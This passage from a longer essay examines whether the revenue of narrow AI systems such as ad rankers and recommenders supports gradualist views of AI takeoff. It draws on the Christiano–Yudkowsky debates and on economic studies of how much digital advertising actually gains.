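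Early models could earn money despite their mistakes because the mistakes did little harm. On the Technology Policy Institute panel in 2024, Bresnahan pointed out that all modern AI is statistical and will sometimes be wrong, which limited its first valuable uses to low-stakes decisions. If Amazon shows a shopper four products and three are useless, the shopper makes up for the model's errors by ignoring those three.

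A reader could accept all this and still doubt that a slightly worse AI must have nearly the same effect as a better one. The standard counterexample is the chimpanzee, which shared an ancestor with humans only a few million years ago and has a similar brain, but can't build power stations. If the gap between general AI and its nearest precursor is like the gap between humans and chimpanzees, the precursor might be worth very little.

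Christiano answered that natural selection favored chimpanzees that survived and reproduced in the forest, where skill at science or technology made little difference. When nothing selects for an ability, large and easy improvements to it can go unmade for millions of years, and then a small change can produce many of them at once. An ability under constant selection has fewer easy improvements left, so it tends to improve more steadily. People building AI will select for usefulness throughout, so Christiano concluded that progress in usefulness was "much more likely to be linear".

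He also accepted a reader's restatement of this in terms of trade-offs. Developers must give up some of one quality to get more of another, such as speed for breadth, and the best available combinations improve slowly. A system that was suddenly better in every respect would have to jump past all of them at once.

Online advertising companies selected their models for usefulness to themselves, and it is hard to think of an industry that did so more directly. They trained the models on clicks, installs and viewing time, and tested changes on live users before adopting them. But Bresnahan told the panel that, for the sake of economic growth, predicting which ad he would click on Facebook was "not the prediction problem I would have picked to do first". Companies worked on it first because it was the most valuable to them.

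Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted that developers would select as well as Christiano's argument about evolution requires. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), he asked whether people would keep finding every simple change that would make AI much more powerful, and put the chance at about 30 percent. Researchers had already neglected neural networks for years after a critical book, *Perceptrons*, appeared in 1969. Ngo also thought that developers might only be able to train for what they can measure, and so repeat some of evolution's mistakes.

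YouTube had a small version of that last problem with deceptive titles, until its engineers ranked videos by watch time instead of clicks. A gradualist can say the company had a strong reason to correct the error, since people who abandon videos see fewer ads. But the engineers could see what was wrong, whereas Ngo was worried about improvements nobody has thought of, which a profitable industry can miss for a long time.

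The last part of Christiano's case is that a useful technology earns revenue, which attracts investment, which uses up the easy improvements. He explained this most fully in his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, when they discussed AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. Christiano accepted that AlphaGo had been a real jump. His best guess was that AlphaZero, a later version, was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. He attributed this to how little anyone had previously invested in Go programs. He expected jumps to be much rarer where companies already spend heavily and care about the result.

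He described the disagreement as one between "innovation" and "industry". An innovation starts small and usually has little effect on the economy at first. By the time it has a large effect, many people are working on it and its progress has become easier to predict. He thought deep learning had already reached that stage, and called it "an absolutely stereotypical industry that is scaling up rapidly in an increasingly predictable way".

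He was talking about deep learning in general, but the advertising business fits the description well. Hundreds of billions of dollars a year depended on ranking, so a small improvement could pay for a large team of engineers. When the embedding tables grew too big for ordinary hardware to handle efficiently, people worked on that too. The RecNMP paper, for example, proposes doing part of the calculation close to the memory that holds the tables. If anyone at the companies had known of a cheap way to make these models much better, the companies would soon have used it.

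Revenue growth is weaker evidence of steady progress than the modest gains in the published tests, which compare one model with another on the same task. Revenue is the combined spending of millions of advertisers, who take time to change their budgets, so it could rise smoothly even if the model behind it had improved all at once. Meta's advertising revenue rose by 21 percent in 2020 and 37 percent in 2021, which is fast but hardly a break with the past, and the 2021 figure includes a recovery from the first year of the pandemic.

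Google and Facebook were already earning a great deal from learned ranking when Christiano wrote in 2018, so his argument explains the industry's existence rather than predicting it. The industry is still some evidence for gradualism, which would have been harder to defend if AI had earned almost nothing until it could hold a conversation. It would be stronger evidence if gradualists had forecast it in 2000.

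### Whether an ordinary technology would look the same

Bresnahan's own findings support a serious objection. He saw the largest effects of AI in a narrow range of industries and functions, mainly the production, distribution and marketing of mass-market consumer goods. A takeoff might well begin in a few profitable places, but technologies that never cause a takeoff also begin that way. Spreadsheets and databases, for example, earned a lot of money early on for the firms best placed to use them.

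These sums do not help distinguish the two. World output was a little under $100 trillion in 2021, so the 19 percent annual growth in Christiano's test would have added some $18 trillion in one year, around fifty times what the three firms earned from ads. Advertising alone could never grow that large, because businesses will spend only a limited share of their income on it. Growth that fast would require AI to become similarly valuable in many other industries.

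*What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (Bresnahan, 2024), where "GPT" means general-purpose technology, described the early commercial uses of AI as "narrow but extremely profitable". It said that comparable uses throughout the economy would lead to a growth boom, but that these would require new innovations, which Bresnahan didn't assume would come quickly. In a panel discussion, he called AI, so far, basically a continuation of the computer and communications revolution. He said the firms that had done best with it, such as Google and Facebook, were already large and almost purely digital. Adopters with less spectacular results had also mostly gone digital before they took up AI. At nearly all the remaining companies, he said, somebody was experimenting with a language model and finding it useful, but the companies were not yet using the models deeply.

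He and the economist Carol Corrado gave several reasons for the slow spread. Outside advertising and cheap retail, mistakes usually cost more, and someone has to invent a way of working that makes them tolerable. Corrado described how the engineering company Siemens did this in factories. At first, its software only advised a worker when to adjust a dial. The companies compared the advice with what the worker did, and let the software turn the dial itself once its advice was right 99.9 percent of the time. That took years for a single dial, and Bresnahan estimated that the economy as a whole would take decades. Corrado added that a company can copy a rival's algorithm almost for free but can't copy the private data behind it, so each firm has to collect its own.

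Gradualists can accept much of this. Christiano told Yudkowsky in 2021 that he expected AI to resemble early computers, airplanes, cars and solar panels, whereas he took Yudkowsky to expect something like nuclear weapons. He had in mind a technology that starts in a few industries, then improves and spreads. Christiano and Bresnahan differ over how far and how fast this process goes. Computers contributed to a burst of productivity growth in the 1990s, but it amounted to a percentage point or two a year, and Bresnahan called it a "blip".

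The gradualist's best reply is that the obstacles Bresnahan and Corrado describe are partly limits of narrow systems. A click model cannot redesign a factory's procedures so that its own errors do less harm, and it needs a lot of data about each new task. A more general system might help with the redesign and need much less data from each firm. If so, AI's spread would speed up as the technology improved, to a much greater degree than happened with computers. Bresnahan allows for some of this, since he hoped that generative AI would make complicated software easier for ordinary employees to use, as the graphical interface had done for the personal computer. The history of advertising cannot show how much faster that would make the spread, because the companies that sold ads had the data and a digital business from the start, and their systems' mistakes did little harm.

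## The case that value from narrow systems says little about general AI

If AI needs generality to spread beyond advertising, the earnings of narrow systems may provide little evidence about what will happen when general AI arrives. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for this conclusion in his 2021 debates with Paul Christiano. He accepted that AI was already useful but denied that the usefulness of one system shows how powerful the next will be.

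### Most of the technology, little of the effect

Christiano had argued that an AI slightly worse than an extremely powerful one would change the world almost as much. Yudkowsky called this inference invalid. If a powerful AI depends on twenty critical insights, an earlier system with nineteen of them has 95 percent of the technology, but it need not have 95 percent of the intelligence, or even 10 percent of the effect on the world.

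One of Yudkowsky's examples was the nuclear pile. When an atom splits in a pile of uranium, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. After 10,000 rounds, the rate of splitting in a pile with a factor of 0.999 has fallen to about 1/22,000 of its starting value, while in a pile with a factor of 1.001 it has risen to about 22,000 times its starting value, though the two piles are almost identical in their engineering. Yudkowsky granted that a nearly critical pile existed before the first critical one at the University of Chicago, but only by about an hour. He expected self-improving AI to behave similarly, with little happening below some threshold and a great deal just above it.

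Christiano thought people would see any such threshold coming. He proposed asking how long a given AI would need, without human help, to improve itself to a vastly higher level. He guessed that this time would halve about every year, so an AI that needed two years would appear long before one that needed two hours. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who joined the debate, pointed out that a weak enough system would never get there, so its time is infinite. She suggested that Yudkowsky expected the first finite time to be short and Christiano expected it to be long. Christiano agreed that this was probably their main disagreement.

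Yudkowsky's other main example was the chimpanzee, which he thought had at least 95 percent of the human brain's technology and less than 10 percent of the human effect on the environment. Christiano answered that natural selection had not optimized chimpanzees to be useful. Yudkowsky replied that it had not optimized humans to be nuclear engineers either. It favored early humans who could chip handaxes and outwit one another, and the same kind of brain could later design power stations. He concluded that a small change to some designs can make a very wide range of problems solvable at once. AI developers might make such a change before weaker systems have had time to spread through the economy.

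It is uncertain how small the change in our ancestors was. Christiano guessed that humans differ from chimpanzees mostly in brain size, or in changes that tend to accompany size. Yudkowsky replied that elephants have brains three to four times as large as ours, so size cannot be enough without the right algorithms. Christiano answered that elephants need much of that brain to operate a large body. If Christiano is right, human intelligence came at the end of a long expansion in primate brains and looks less like the result of crossing a threshold.

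Christiano also accepted nuclear weapons as the nearest historical case to what Yudkowsky expected, but he considered them extreme. Even the atomic bomb took years and cost tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35 percent of the world's spending on munitions. The Wright brothers' airplane had to become much better before it mattered economically. Yudkowsky's examples prove that a close precursor can be almost worthless, but not that AI's precursors will be.

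### Why he discounts money made along the way

Yudkowsky conceded that "whole industries do sometimes make some money along the way" to their most powerful technology. He imagined a company that sells superhuman translation, perhaps very profitably, for six months before somebody builds an AI that kills everyone.

He gave little weight to such profits partly because the important invention may come from a neglected part of a well-funded field. The Wright brothers spent a tiny fraction of what the world spent on developing machines for travel, and the first nuclear pile was a small part of all military research. On this view, hundreds of billions of dollars in AI revenue would not show that anyone had invested heavily in the design that leads to general AI. Christiano found this hard to believe. He argued that if a world-changing system could come out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion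 a year should sometimes do so too.

Yudkowsky explained their absence by arguing that the economy blocks most of what a moderately clever system could offer. He said that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay was bureaucratic. A self-driving car that handles 99 percent of road situations is worth almost nothing if nobody is allowed to put it on the road. He therefore expected world output to stay near its trend until an AI could act without anyone's permission.

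Advertising largely avoided these obstacles. A search engine did not need a regulator's approval to change its click model. Clicks are also very easy to collect, and Yudkowsky expected existing methods to succeed on that kind of data. When Christiano asked him whether he would be surprised to see AI become a big deal within ten years without becoming general, Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised. He would suppose that people had made progress in areas with "self-play or massively collectible datasets".

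The advertising industry is therefore compatible with his view, though he did not predict it. Christiano complained that the view ruled out very little in advance.

### Where the value of better ad ranking runs out

Cotra asked Yudkowsky about two existing uses of AI. Google was using machine learning to share work among its TPUs, the chips it designs for AI, and programmers were starting to use Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. Yudkowsky thought Codex mattered far more. He said load sharing had "an obvious saturation point as a world economic input", while a much stronger version of Codex could be an input in many more places.

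Suppose Google's chips are busy 80 percent of the time. A perfect load balancer could keep them busy all the time, giving Google 25 percent more computing, but the gains would saturate there because the balancer could not be improved further. A better coding model can help with any task that involves software, including designing the next chip and the next load balancer. Yudkowsky was less sure how much this would be worth. He guessed that ten times as many programmers would not raise world output much, but he thought he could easily be wrong.

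Cotra replied that Google had been free to adopt load sharing, and would be free to adopt the next improvement to its hardware, software or logistics. She had not meant that load sharing itself could grow without limit. Even if the gains from each use level off, many uses could still add up to a large effect, provided developers keep finding new ones.

Neither side applied the distinction to advertising, so the following is an inference from what they said about chips and code. Ad ranking looks much more like load sharing. In the earlier auction, a thousand views could bring ad A 10 clicks worth $2.00 each or ad B 50 clicks worth $0.50 each. Always showing B gives advertisers $25 worth of clicks. A perfect model would predict exactly who would click on which ad. If nobody would click on both, it could deliver all 60 clicks, worth $45. No model, however intelligent, could get more than that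 from those views and two ads. A larger choice of ads would raise the limit, but advertisers still won't pay more for a click than they expect to earn from it.

The same models cannot be plotted on Christiano's graph of self-improvement, because an ad ranker would only estimate clicks even if it ran for a thousand years. A long series of better ad rankers therefore does not show that the time to self-improvement is falling.

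By 2026 ad ranking was still improving. At Meta, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLaTTE*, used transformers to read histories of up to 5,000 actions by a user. They found that the gain in accuracy grew with the logarithm of the computation:

gain = α × log₁₀(computation) + constant

Each tenfold increase in computation therefore brought the same gain, which α measures. A version in live use raised conversions, meaning purchases and other actions that advertisers want, by 4.3 percent on Facebook's feed and short videos. Meta can profit from much smaller improvements. According to Xiong and colleagues, a 0.02 percent reduction in their measure of prediction error noticeably affects revenue. A firm of that size could pay for small gains for many years before it reached the limit, and the result would be an excellent ad ranker that could do nothing else.

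### What a recommender knows

As with Facebook's DLRM, most of what an older recommender learns is about particular users and items. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes the best model that YouTube had been using to find candidate videos. Only 0.4 percent of that model's parameters were in its neural network. Most of the rest were embeddings for video IDs, which numbered on the order of ten million.

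An ID is an arbitrary label, such as "video 48213". Its embedding may reflect that people who watch this video often later watch a certain cooking channel. That is valuable to YouTube, but on another company's site the same label would refer to something else or to nothing. *NineRec* (2023) gives the example that TikTok may not share its user or video IDs with YouTube. Moving only the neural network would not help much, because it was trained to work with the old embeddings.

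*Where to Go Next for Recommender Systems?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the weaknesses of ID-based models, including this one, after such models had dominated recommendation research for over a decade. By then, researchers on language and vision had general-purpose models that they could adapt to new tasks. *TransRec* (2022) observed that recommendation had no accepted way of building such a model, and gave the dominance of IDs as a main reason.

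The training data is narrow too. A click log records whether people clicked, but not why. A model can fit a log of clicks on running shoe ads very well without learning what a running shoe is.

Language models are first trained on text, in which the same words mean roughly the same thing whoever publishes them. During this pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word. Information about geography helps the model predict how a sentence about France continues, and information about what a program does helps it predict the program's next line. Nobody has to label the examples, because the text already contains the answers. Developers can then adapt the model to many jobs. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such foundation models as a common base for task-specific ones, and as "inherently incomplete" until somebody adapts them. Language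 models also produce text, which can be a diagnosis, a plan or a computer program, whereas a click model produces a probability.

Engineers could make recommenders more portable by replacing each ID with the item's title or picture. Yuan and colleagues tested this on news, clothing and video. They measured the hit rate, which is how often the item a person chose next was in the model's top ten. With a modern network for predicting sequences of choices, the best content-based model scored 18.7 percent on news, against 17.7 percent for the ID-based model. It scored 7.2 against 6.8 percent on clothing, and 3.3 against 3.0 percent on video. Training the content-based models could take more than a hundred times as much computation as training the ID-based ones.

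These results depended on retraining the text and image models on people's choices, because general training on language and pictures was not enough to predict those choices well. When Yuan and colleagues left a pretrained text model unchanged, the hit rate on news fell to 13.9 percent. With an unchanged image model, the hit rate on video fell to 0.8 percent.

Xie (2024) reported in *ID-centric pre-training for recommendation* that the behavioral information in ID embeddings still mattered more than text, even in recommenders that used language models. The most valuable knowledge in these systems was also the hardest to transfer, so firms that wanted accurate recommendations had a good reason to keep using IDs. This is a problem for Christiano's argument that developers will make steady progress because they select for usefulness. Recommender engineers did select for usefulness, and for about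 a decade it led them to a design with very little generality.

### Recent transfer between recommenders

Since about 2025, recommenders have become noticeably less narrow. Many new designs describe an item by its content. *RecGPT* (2025) represents every item by its text, so the system can handle a new product or a new kind of catalog without retraining. Others use semantic IDs, which are short sequences of codes that a program derives from an item's content. Two videos about marathon training might have the codes 812-41-7 and 812-41-96, which start the same way because the videos share a subject. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial on the method, presents it as a way to apply what a system learns from one catalog to another without matching their items one by one. One of the open problems it lists is keeping the codes stable as a catalog changes.

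YouTube now uses semantic IDs in a system that He and colleagues built from Google's Gemini language models. They trained four versions to separate the value of the language model from that of further pretraining on YouTube's viewing histories and video descriptions. The table gives the share of cases in which the right video was among the top ten suggestions.

| Starting point | Without pretraining on YouTube data | With pretraining on YouTube data |
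|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Pretrained language model | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Starting from a language model helped, so some of what it had learned from text carried over to choosing videos. But training on YouTube's data helped more, and after that training, starting from a language model added only 0.01. In a live test, adding the new system's suggestions raised the click rate by 0.8 percent for long videos and 5 percent for short ones, compared with adding the same number of suggestions from the old model.

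The harder test is to use a recommender on a catalog it has never seen. Shaik, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, trained a model on five of Amazon's product categories and then used it unchanged on ten others with different users and items. In seven of the ten, it beat every other method that had no training on the new categories. More variety in the training data raised the hit rate on books from 0.16 percent with three training categories to 0.55 percent with five. These rates are low because the model had to choose from the entire catalog, which could contain hundreds of thousands of items.

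The model still did much better after some training on the new category. Its hit rate rose from 0.55 to 1.03 percent on books and from 0.7 to 6 percent on software. All the data came from Amazon. The model also processed each item's description with a text encoder pretrained on ordinary language, so even this transfer between recommenders depended partly on language pretraining.

Other results are more favorable to transfer. A recommender in *Inductive Transfer Learning for Graph-Based Recommenders* (2025) came within 5 percent of a fully trained model on three data sets it had not seen, though it did worse on two others until it had trained on them. In *RecBase*, Zhou, Gan and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on recommendation data from many domains. On unfamiliar data, it matched or beat language models with up to 7 billion parameters. *Breaking the Information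 Silo* (2026) presents a system that turns people's behavior into written descriptions of their tastes and transfers these between Amazon's books, the book site Goodreads and the game store Steam. Transfer from games to books was not systematically worse than transfer between the two book sites.

*Evaluating Recabilities of Foundation Models* (2025), the broadest comparison, covers 19 models and 15 data sets. It concludes that learning from other data sets gives a model a useful start but rarely beats training on the domain in question. Transfer is easier inside one company, where the users are the same. In *LFM4Ads*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese technology firm Tencent pretrained a large model on both ads and ordinary content, then passed what it had learned to the smaller models that serve particular parts of the business. The value of goods sold through the company's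 ads rose by 2.45 percent. When they fed the large model's internal results to the smaller models as an extra input, those from the middle layers worked best, perhaps because the deepest layers were too specialized for the original task.

What a recommender learns can now be used outside the firm that trained it, but all of this transfer is from one recommendation problem to another. None of these systems learned from clicks how to write a program or plan an experiment. Where language models were involved, general knowledge from text improved the recommender. To treat ad ranking as an early stage of general AI, a gradualist would need transfer in the other direction, from recommenders to general abilities.

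### Building general ability from many specialized systems

One reply is that general AI might be the sum of many narrow abilities, so that every profitable narrow system is partial progress toward it. Robin Hanson held a version of this view in the 2008 debate. He praised Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and agreed with Lenat that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. He thought an AI's power would come mostly from a huge stock of such knowledge and less from a brilliant overall design, and he expected projects that shared their work to beat those that did not.

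Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed a related idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded job such as translating a document, designing a part or testing a design. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could produce a service for almost any task. General intelligence would then belong to the whole collection, and no single system would need it. Ad ranking would be an early and very profitable service in this collection. If Drexler is right, revenue from narrow systems measures how much of the collection already exists.

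Developers made each of the general models of 2026 by training one large network on an enormous range of text and other data, rather than by joining separate programs for translation, coding and medicine. The same network learned to do all three. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the breadth of GPT-3 had refuted Hanson's "fond dreams of domain specificity".

Hanson was closer to the truth about how much content matters. General models have a fairly simple basic design and owe much of their ability to the vast amount of material they learned from. But that material was text people had written for one another, and it did not include what ad models had learned about who clicks on what.

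Drexler's account has held up better, because he allowed services to draw on broad knowledge of the world. Companies now run copies of a general model as teams of agents with separate jobs, and they adapt such models into specialized products, as YouTube did with Gemini. But the general model came first, and the specialized services were built from it. Revenue from ad rankers may have helped pay for that model, or for the hardware and research behind it, but the rankers were not components of it.

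None of this establishes that general AI arrives abruptly. Companies sold weaker predecessors of the general models of 2026 for years, and those predecessors were language models. Events have therefore favored Yudkowsky's view of where generality would come from, but the steady rise in language models' usefulness looks more like what Christiano expected.

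## The case that the revenue was large but the economic gain was small

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about what profitable narrow systems imply for general AI, but neither questioned whether the profits reflected a gain to the economy. Customers can pay a great deal for something that leaves the economy no better off. A third position is that much of the roughly $355 billion that Google, Meta and Amazon earned from ads in 2021 was money that had moved from newspapers to websites or from one seller to another. If so, advertising is a poor example of weak AI having large economic effects.

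No single author makes the whole case. Robin Hanson supplied an argument about what better prediction is worth, and most of the evidence comes from economists who were studying advertising or productivity for other reasons.

### What better prediction is worth to most firms

In a 2016 blog post, *This AI boom will also bust*, Hanson compared machine learning to an innovation in pipes. If the innovation makes every kind of pipe cheaper, the total gain could be as large as the world's current spending on pipes. If it improves only the very largest pipes, the demonstrations are dramatic but the gain is smaller, because most of the value of pipes is in the small ones.

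He thought the new learning methods were of the second kind. They worked best with huge amounts of data and needed expensive specialists, while most firms had small prediction problems. A computer scientist had told him that most firms wanting advanced machine learning really needed "linear regression on cleaned-up data". Linear regression, a much older method, predicts a number by adding up weighted inputs.

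The value of a better prediction method depends on the firm using it. A bakery that throws away $20 worth of bread a day could save at most $7,300 a year with a perfect forecast of demand, which is not enough to pay an engineer. Meta can profit from cutting its prediction error by 0.02 percent.

Hanson also listed obstacles that better algorithms would not remove. A firm's data may be in the wrong form, the department that holds it may not want to share it, and acting on a prediction may require a reorganization. He also suspected that fashion was leading managers to push staff to use expensive methods on problems that didn't need them. The losses from this might outweigh the gains from the few big successes.

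Hanson then proposed a test. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk from computers, perhaps within a decade or two. Hanson reasoned that a technology able to do that would be creating value equal to a substantial fraction of the world economy, and that its sellers would be earning a similar fraction of world income. By his reasoning, prediction firms should be growing enormously and succeeding in a very wide range of industries. Instead, he heard that most attempts to use the new methods produced less value than the old methods would have.

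Much of this rested on what people in the field had told him, but later surveys fit it fairly well. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, Highfill and Samuels (2026) reported that 3.4 percent of private companies used AI in 2018 and 5.2 percent in 2022. These figures include companies that had only tested it. The 2018 survey's definition of AI explicitly covered website recommendations and sales forecasts, so pre-generative machine learning counted.

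Hanson was wrong that the boom would soon bust. It has grown a great deal since 2016, though mostly because of language models, which do much more than predict numbers from a firm's records. His argument about ordinary prediction still explains well why so much of the money went to so few companies. Advertising was one of the very large pipes in his analogy, so the argument limits how far the gains could spread beyond it but leaves open how big they were in advertising itself.

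### Did digital ads add to advertising or replace it?

Advertising's share of the American economy did not grow for most of the period, although it should have if digital ads had simply been added to the older kinds. According to Galbi's table *ad spending* (2008), advertising was 2.5 percent of GDP in 1919, before commercial radio. It fell to 1.2 percent during the Second World War, returned to 2.5 percent in 2000, and was 2.0 percent in 2007. Radio, television and the early internet all arrived in those years without any lasting rise in the share. Purple Motes' *the effects of new advertising media* concluded from the same data that new media had "merely redistributed" the spending.

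Search advertising developed during the last part of that series. Between 2000 and 2007, total ad spending rose by 13 percent while GDP rose by 41 percent, so advertising's share of GDP fell. It continued to fall after the series ended. *Aggregate Advertising Expenditure in the U.S. Economy* (Silk and Berndt, 2020) compares several sources and finds that the share peaked in 2000 at 2.3 or 2.4 percent, depending on the source, and later dropped below 2 percent. Its breakdown of revenue among media companies shows where digital advertising gained its share.

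| Medium | Earlier share of US media ad revenue | Share in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | none before 1996 | almost 48% |
| Newspapers | 37% (1980) | 4% |
| Magazines | 12% (1980) | 3% |
| Radio | 12% (2002) | 6% |
| Printed directories | almost 9% (1991) | under 1% |
| Television | 28% (1996) | 28% |

Print lost the most. Television's share rose to almost 35 percent in 2014 before falling back, so for nearly two decades digital ads took very little from it. The table doesn't prove that digital ads caused all of print's losses, because newspapers would have lost some advertising anyway as readers left. Still, digital revenue appears to have largely replaced existing ad spending rather than added to it.

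A falling share could also mean that advertising became more efficient. Progressive Policy Institute's *The Declining Cost of Advertising* (2019) used a narrower measure and found that American advertising averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 percent of GDP in every decade from the 1950s to the 2000s, then fell to 0.96 percent. It attributed the fall to cheaper and better-targeted ads. Suppose a shop used to spend $100 to reach 50 likely buyers and can now reach them for $70. Advertising revenue falls by $30, but the shop has $30 to spend on something else. In that case, revenue would understate the gain from better prediction.

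Economists cannot easily tell how much of this happened, because they would need to separate the price of advertising from its quantity. Silk and Berndt found that official American price data for digital ads begin only in 2010. By then Google had been selling search ads for about ten years.

In June 2026, Axios' *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP* reported that worldwide advertising revenue had passed its 2000 peak as a share of GDP, based on data from the ad-buying company WPP Media. WPP Media attributed the record to "performance-driven results" and put the combined share of Alphabet, Meta and Amazon at 57.6 percent of the market outside China. The series covers the whole world and starts only in 1999, so it does not contradict the American decline up to 2018, but it does show that advertising's share of GDP is not fixed. Some of the new spending may replace costs that advertising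 statistics never included, such as the fees manufacturers pay shops for good shelf space, but some is probably additional.

Even if every dollar spent on digital advertising had been additional, the economy would have gained only if the ads led to something useful.

### Sales taken from a rival

Suppose a town has two pizza shops that together sell 200 pizzas a week at $10 each, making $5 of profit on each pizza. If neither shop advertises, each sells 100 pizzas. If one buys $100 of ads and the other buys none, the advertiser takes 40 sales from its rival. If both buy the ads, each sells 100 pizzas again.

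| | B does not advertise | B advertises |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not advertise** | A earns $500, B earns $500 | A earns $300, B earns $600 |
| **A advertises** | A earns $600, B earns $300 | A earns $400, B earns $400 |

Pizzeria A earns $100 more by advertising whether or not pizzeria B advertises, and the same is true for B. So both advertise, and each ends up $100 poorer than if neither had. The company selling the ads collects $200 a week, but the town still eats the same 200 pizzas.

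Economists call this business-stealing. GDP does not rise in this example either, because it counts only final goods, and people still spend $2,000 a week on pizza. National accountants treat the ads as a cost of making and selling the pizza. The $200 is revenue for the ad company and an expense for the shops.

The same problem affects the auction described earlier, in which advertiser B valued a click at $0.50, the profit it expected from that click. B would bid just as much for a customer taken from a competitor as for one who would otherwise have bought nothing. So when a more accurate model raises the search engine's revenue by giving B more clicks, some of the extra value may come from B's rivals.

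Across the whole economy, most of the sales that ads cause must replace other sales. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, calculated that American advertising would have to cause about $3,500 to $5,500 of sales per household each year to pay for itself. Because households have limited incomes, a family that buys a new sofa because of an ad will usually spend less on something else.

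Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, counted the targeting and pricing of online ads among the most profitable uses of AI so far, along with automated financial trading. They wrote that both have "many zero-sum aspects". Competing for such gains also uses up real resources, because an engineer who spends a year winning customers from a competitor could have spent it making a better product.

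But advertising that takes business from competitors usually creates some value too. If A makes better pizza, or the same pizza for less, people who switch because of an ad are better off even though the number of pizzas stays the same. Ads also put downward pressure on prices by telling people about cheaper sellers. Advertising is most wasteful when sellers are most alike, and the pizza example assumes identical shops.

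### Ads that change nothing

Some ads do not even take a sale from a rival, because the customer was coming anyway. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014), three economists who worked at eBay, tested how common this was. They began with searches that included the company's name, such as "ebay shoes". In March 2012, eBay stopped buying ads on these searches at Yahoo and Microsoft but continued buying them at Google for comparison. The company kept 99.5 percent of the clicks, because people who no longer saw the ad clicked on the free link instead.

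Their main experiment covered the more than 100 million other keywords and combinations eBay advertised on, such as "used gibson les paul" (a guitar). They turned off these ads on Google for 60 days in 68 of America's 210 media market areas. Sales in those areas had previously followed the same trend as in the rest of the country, so they could attribute any later gap to the missing ads.

Turning off eBay's ads in some areas hardly changed sales there. Having the ads on raised sales by an estimated 0.66 percent, which was too small to distinguish from zero. But purchases by people who had clicked on an eBay ad in the previous 24 hours, the measure advertisers usually rely on, fell by more than 72 percent in the areas without ads. Nearly all the people who would have clicked on an ad reached eBay another way.

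Blake and colleagues then estimated the return on investment (ROI), the gain from the ads as a percentage of their cost. Using public estimates, they put eBay's yearly spending on these ads at $51 million and its American revenue at $2,881 million:

ROI ≈ (0.0066 / 1.0066) × ($2,881 million / $51 million) − 1 ≈ −63%

eBay's ads brought in about $19 million and cost $51 million. A standard comparison of ad spending and sales, without an experiment, would have given a return of more than 4,100 percent, or about 1,600 percent after allowing for differences between places and dates. Both figures are far too high because eBay paid for each click, so it spent most where people were already keen to shop on its site.

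The ads did bring in new users and raise purchases by people who had bought only once or twice in the past year. They had no measurable effect on people who bought more often, but those frequent shoppers did most of the clicking and so accounted for most of what eBay spent on the ads.

A model trained to predict clicks gives high scores to people who are likely to click, including loyal customers who would have bought anyway. It does not estimate how much the ad would change their behavior. A better click model could therefore raise a search engine's revenue partly by finding more people whose behavior the ad doesn't change.

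eBay's results do not settle the question for the whole industry. Blake and colleagues expected similar results for other famous brands, but not for small or new sellers, whom people might never find without an ad. They measured only short-term returns, and a new customer may keep buying for years. They also considered whether companies buy ads on their own names to keep competitors from doing so, which is the same problem the pizza shops faced. But when eBay stopped buying these ads, its competitors did not start buying them.

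### Why advertisers do not find out

Lewis and Rao used data from 25 large experiments to explain how companies could keep paying for ads that lose money. In these experiments, American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on online display ads. Each experiment compared people randomly chosen to see the ads with people who did not see them.

A typical campaign cost $0.14 per person. If the retailer keeps half of each sale as profit, it needs an extra $0.35 in sales per person to earn a 25 percent return, since half of $0.35 is $0.175, 25 percent more than $0.14. Sales during the campaign averaged $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few spent hundreds of dollars. The firm has to detect a $0.35 difference in average sales despite that variation.

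The usual measure of whether such a difference stands out is the t-statistic:

t = √(N/2) × ($0.35 / $75)

Here N is the number of people in each group. With a million people in each, t is 3.3, enough to tell a successful campaign from one that had no effect. With 100,000 in each, t is about 1, and the experiment would miss the effect 74 percent of the time. To distinguish a 15 percent return from a 5 percent loss, a firm would typically need hundreds of millions of person-weeks of data. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao 2015), reported that the typical experiment left a range of uncertainty more than 100 percentage points wide.

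Good targeting makes studies without an experiment even less reliable. Suppose an ad costs half a cent to show and each sale it causes earns $30. To break even, the ad must cause one sale for every 6,000 people who see it. If those people were already ten percentage points more likely to buy than people who do not see it, that difference is 600 times as large as the effect the firm is trying to measure. A more accurate targeting model can make an ad look more effective by choosing people who were going to buy anyway.

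Lewis and Rao also found that similar firms in the same industry spent very different amounts on advertising, as one would expect if none of them knew the right amount. Hanson pointed to an early draft of their paper in *Why Do Firms Buy Ads?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, and wrote that firms "almost never have enough data" to justify believing that ads work.

The experiments undermine the inference from revenue to value. We normally assume that buyers who keep paying for something are getting their money's worth, but that assumption is weak when they can't observe what they got. It is probably stronger for a small online shop that depends on ads for nearly all its customers, since its sales would visibly collapse if useful ads stopped. The experiments don't show that ads fail, because a firm that can't tell a good campaign from a bad one might spend too little as easily as too much.

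### Advances in AI beside slow growth in productivity

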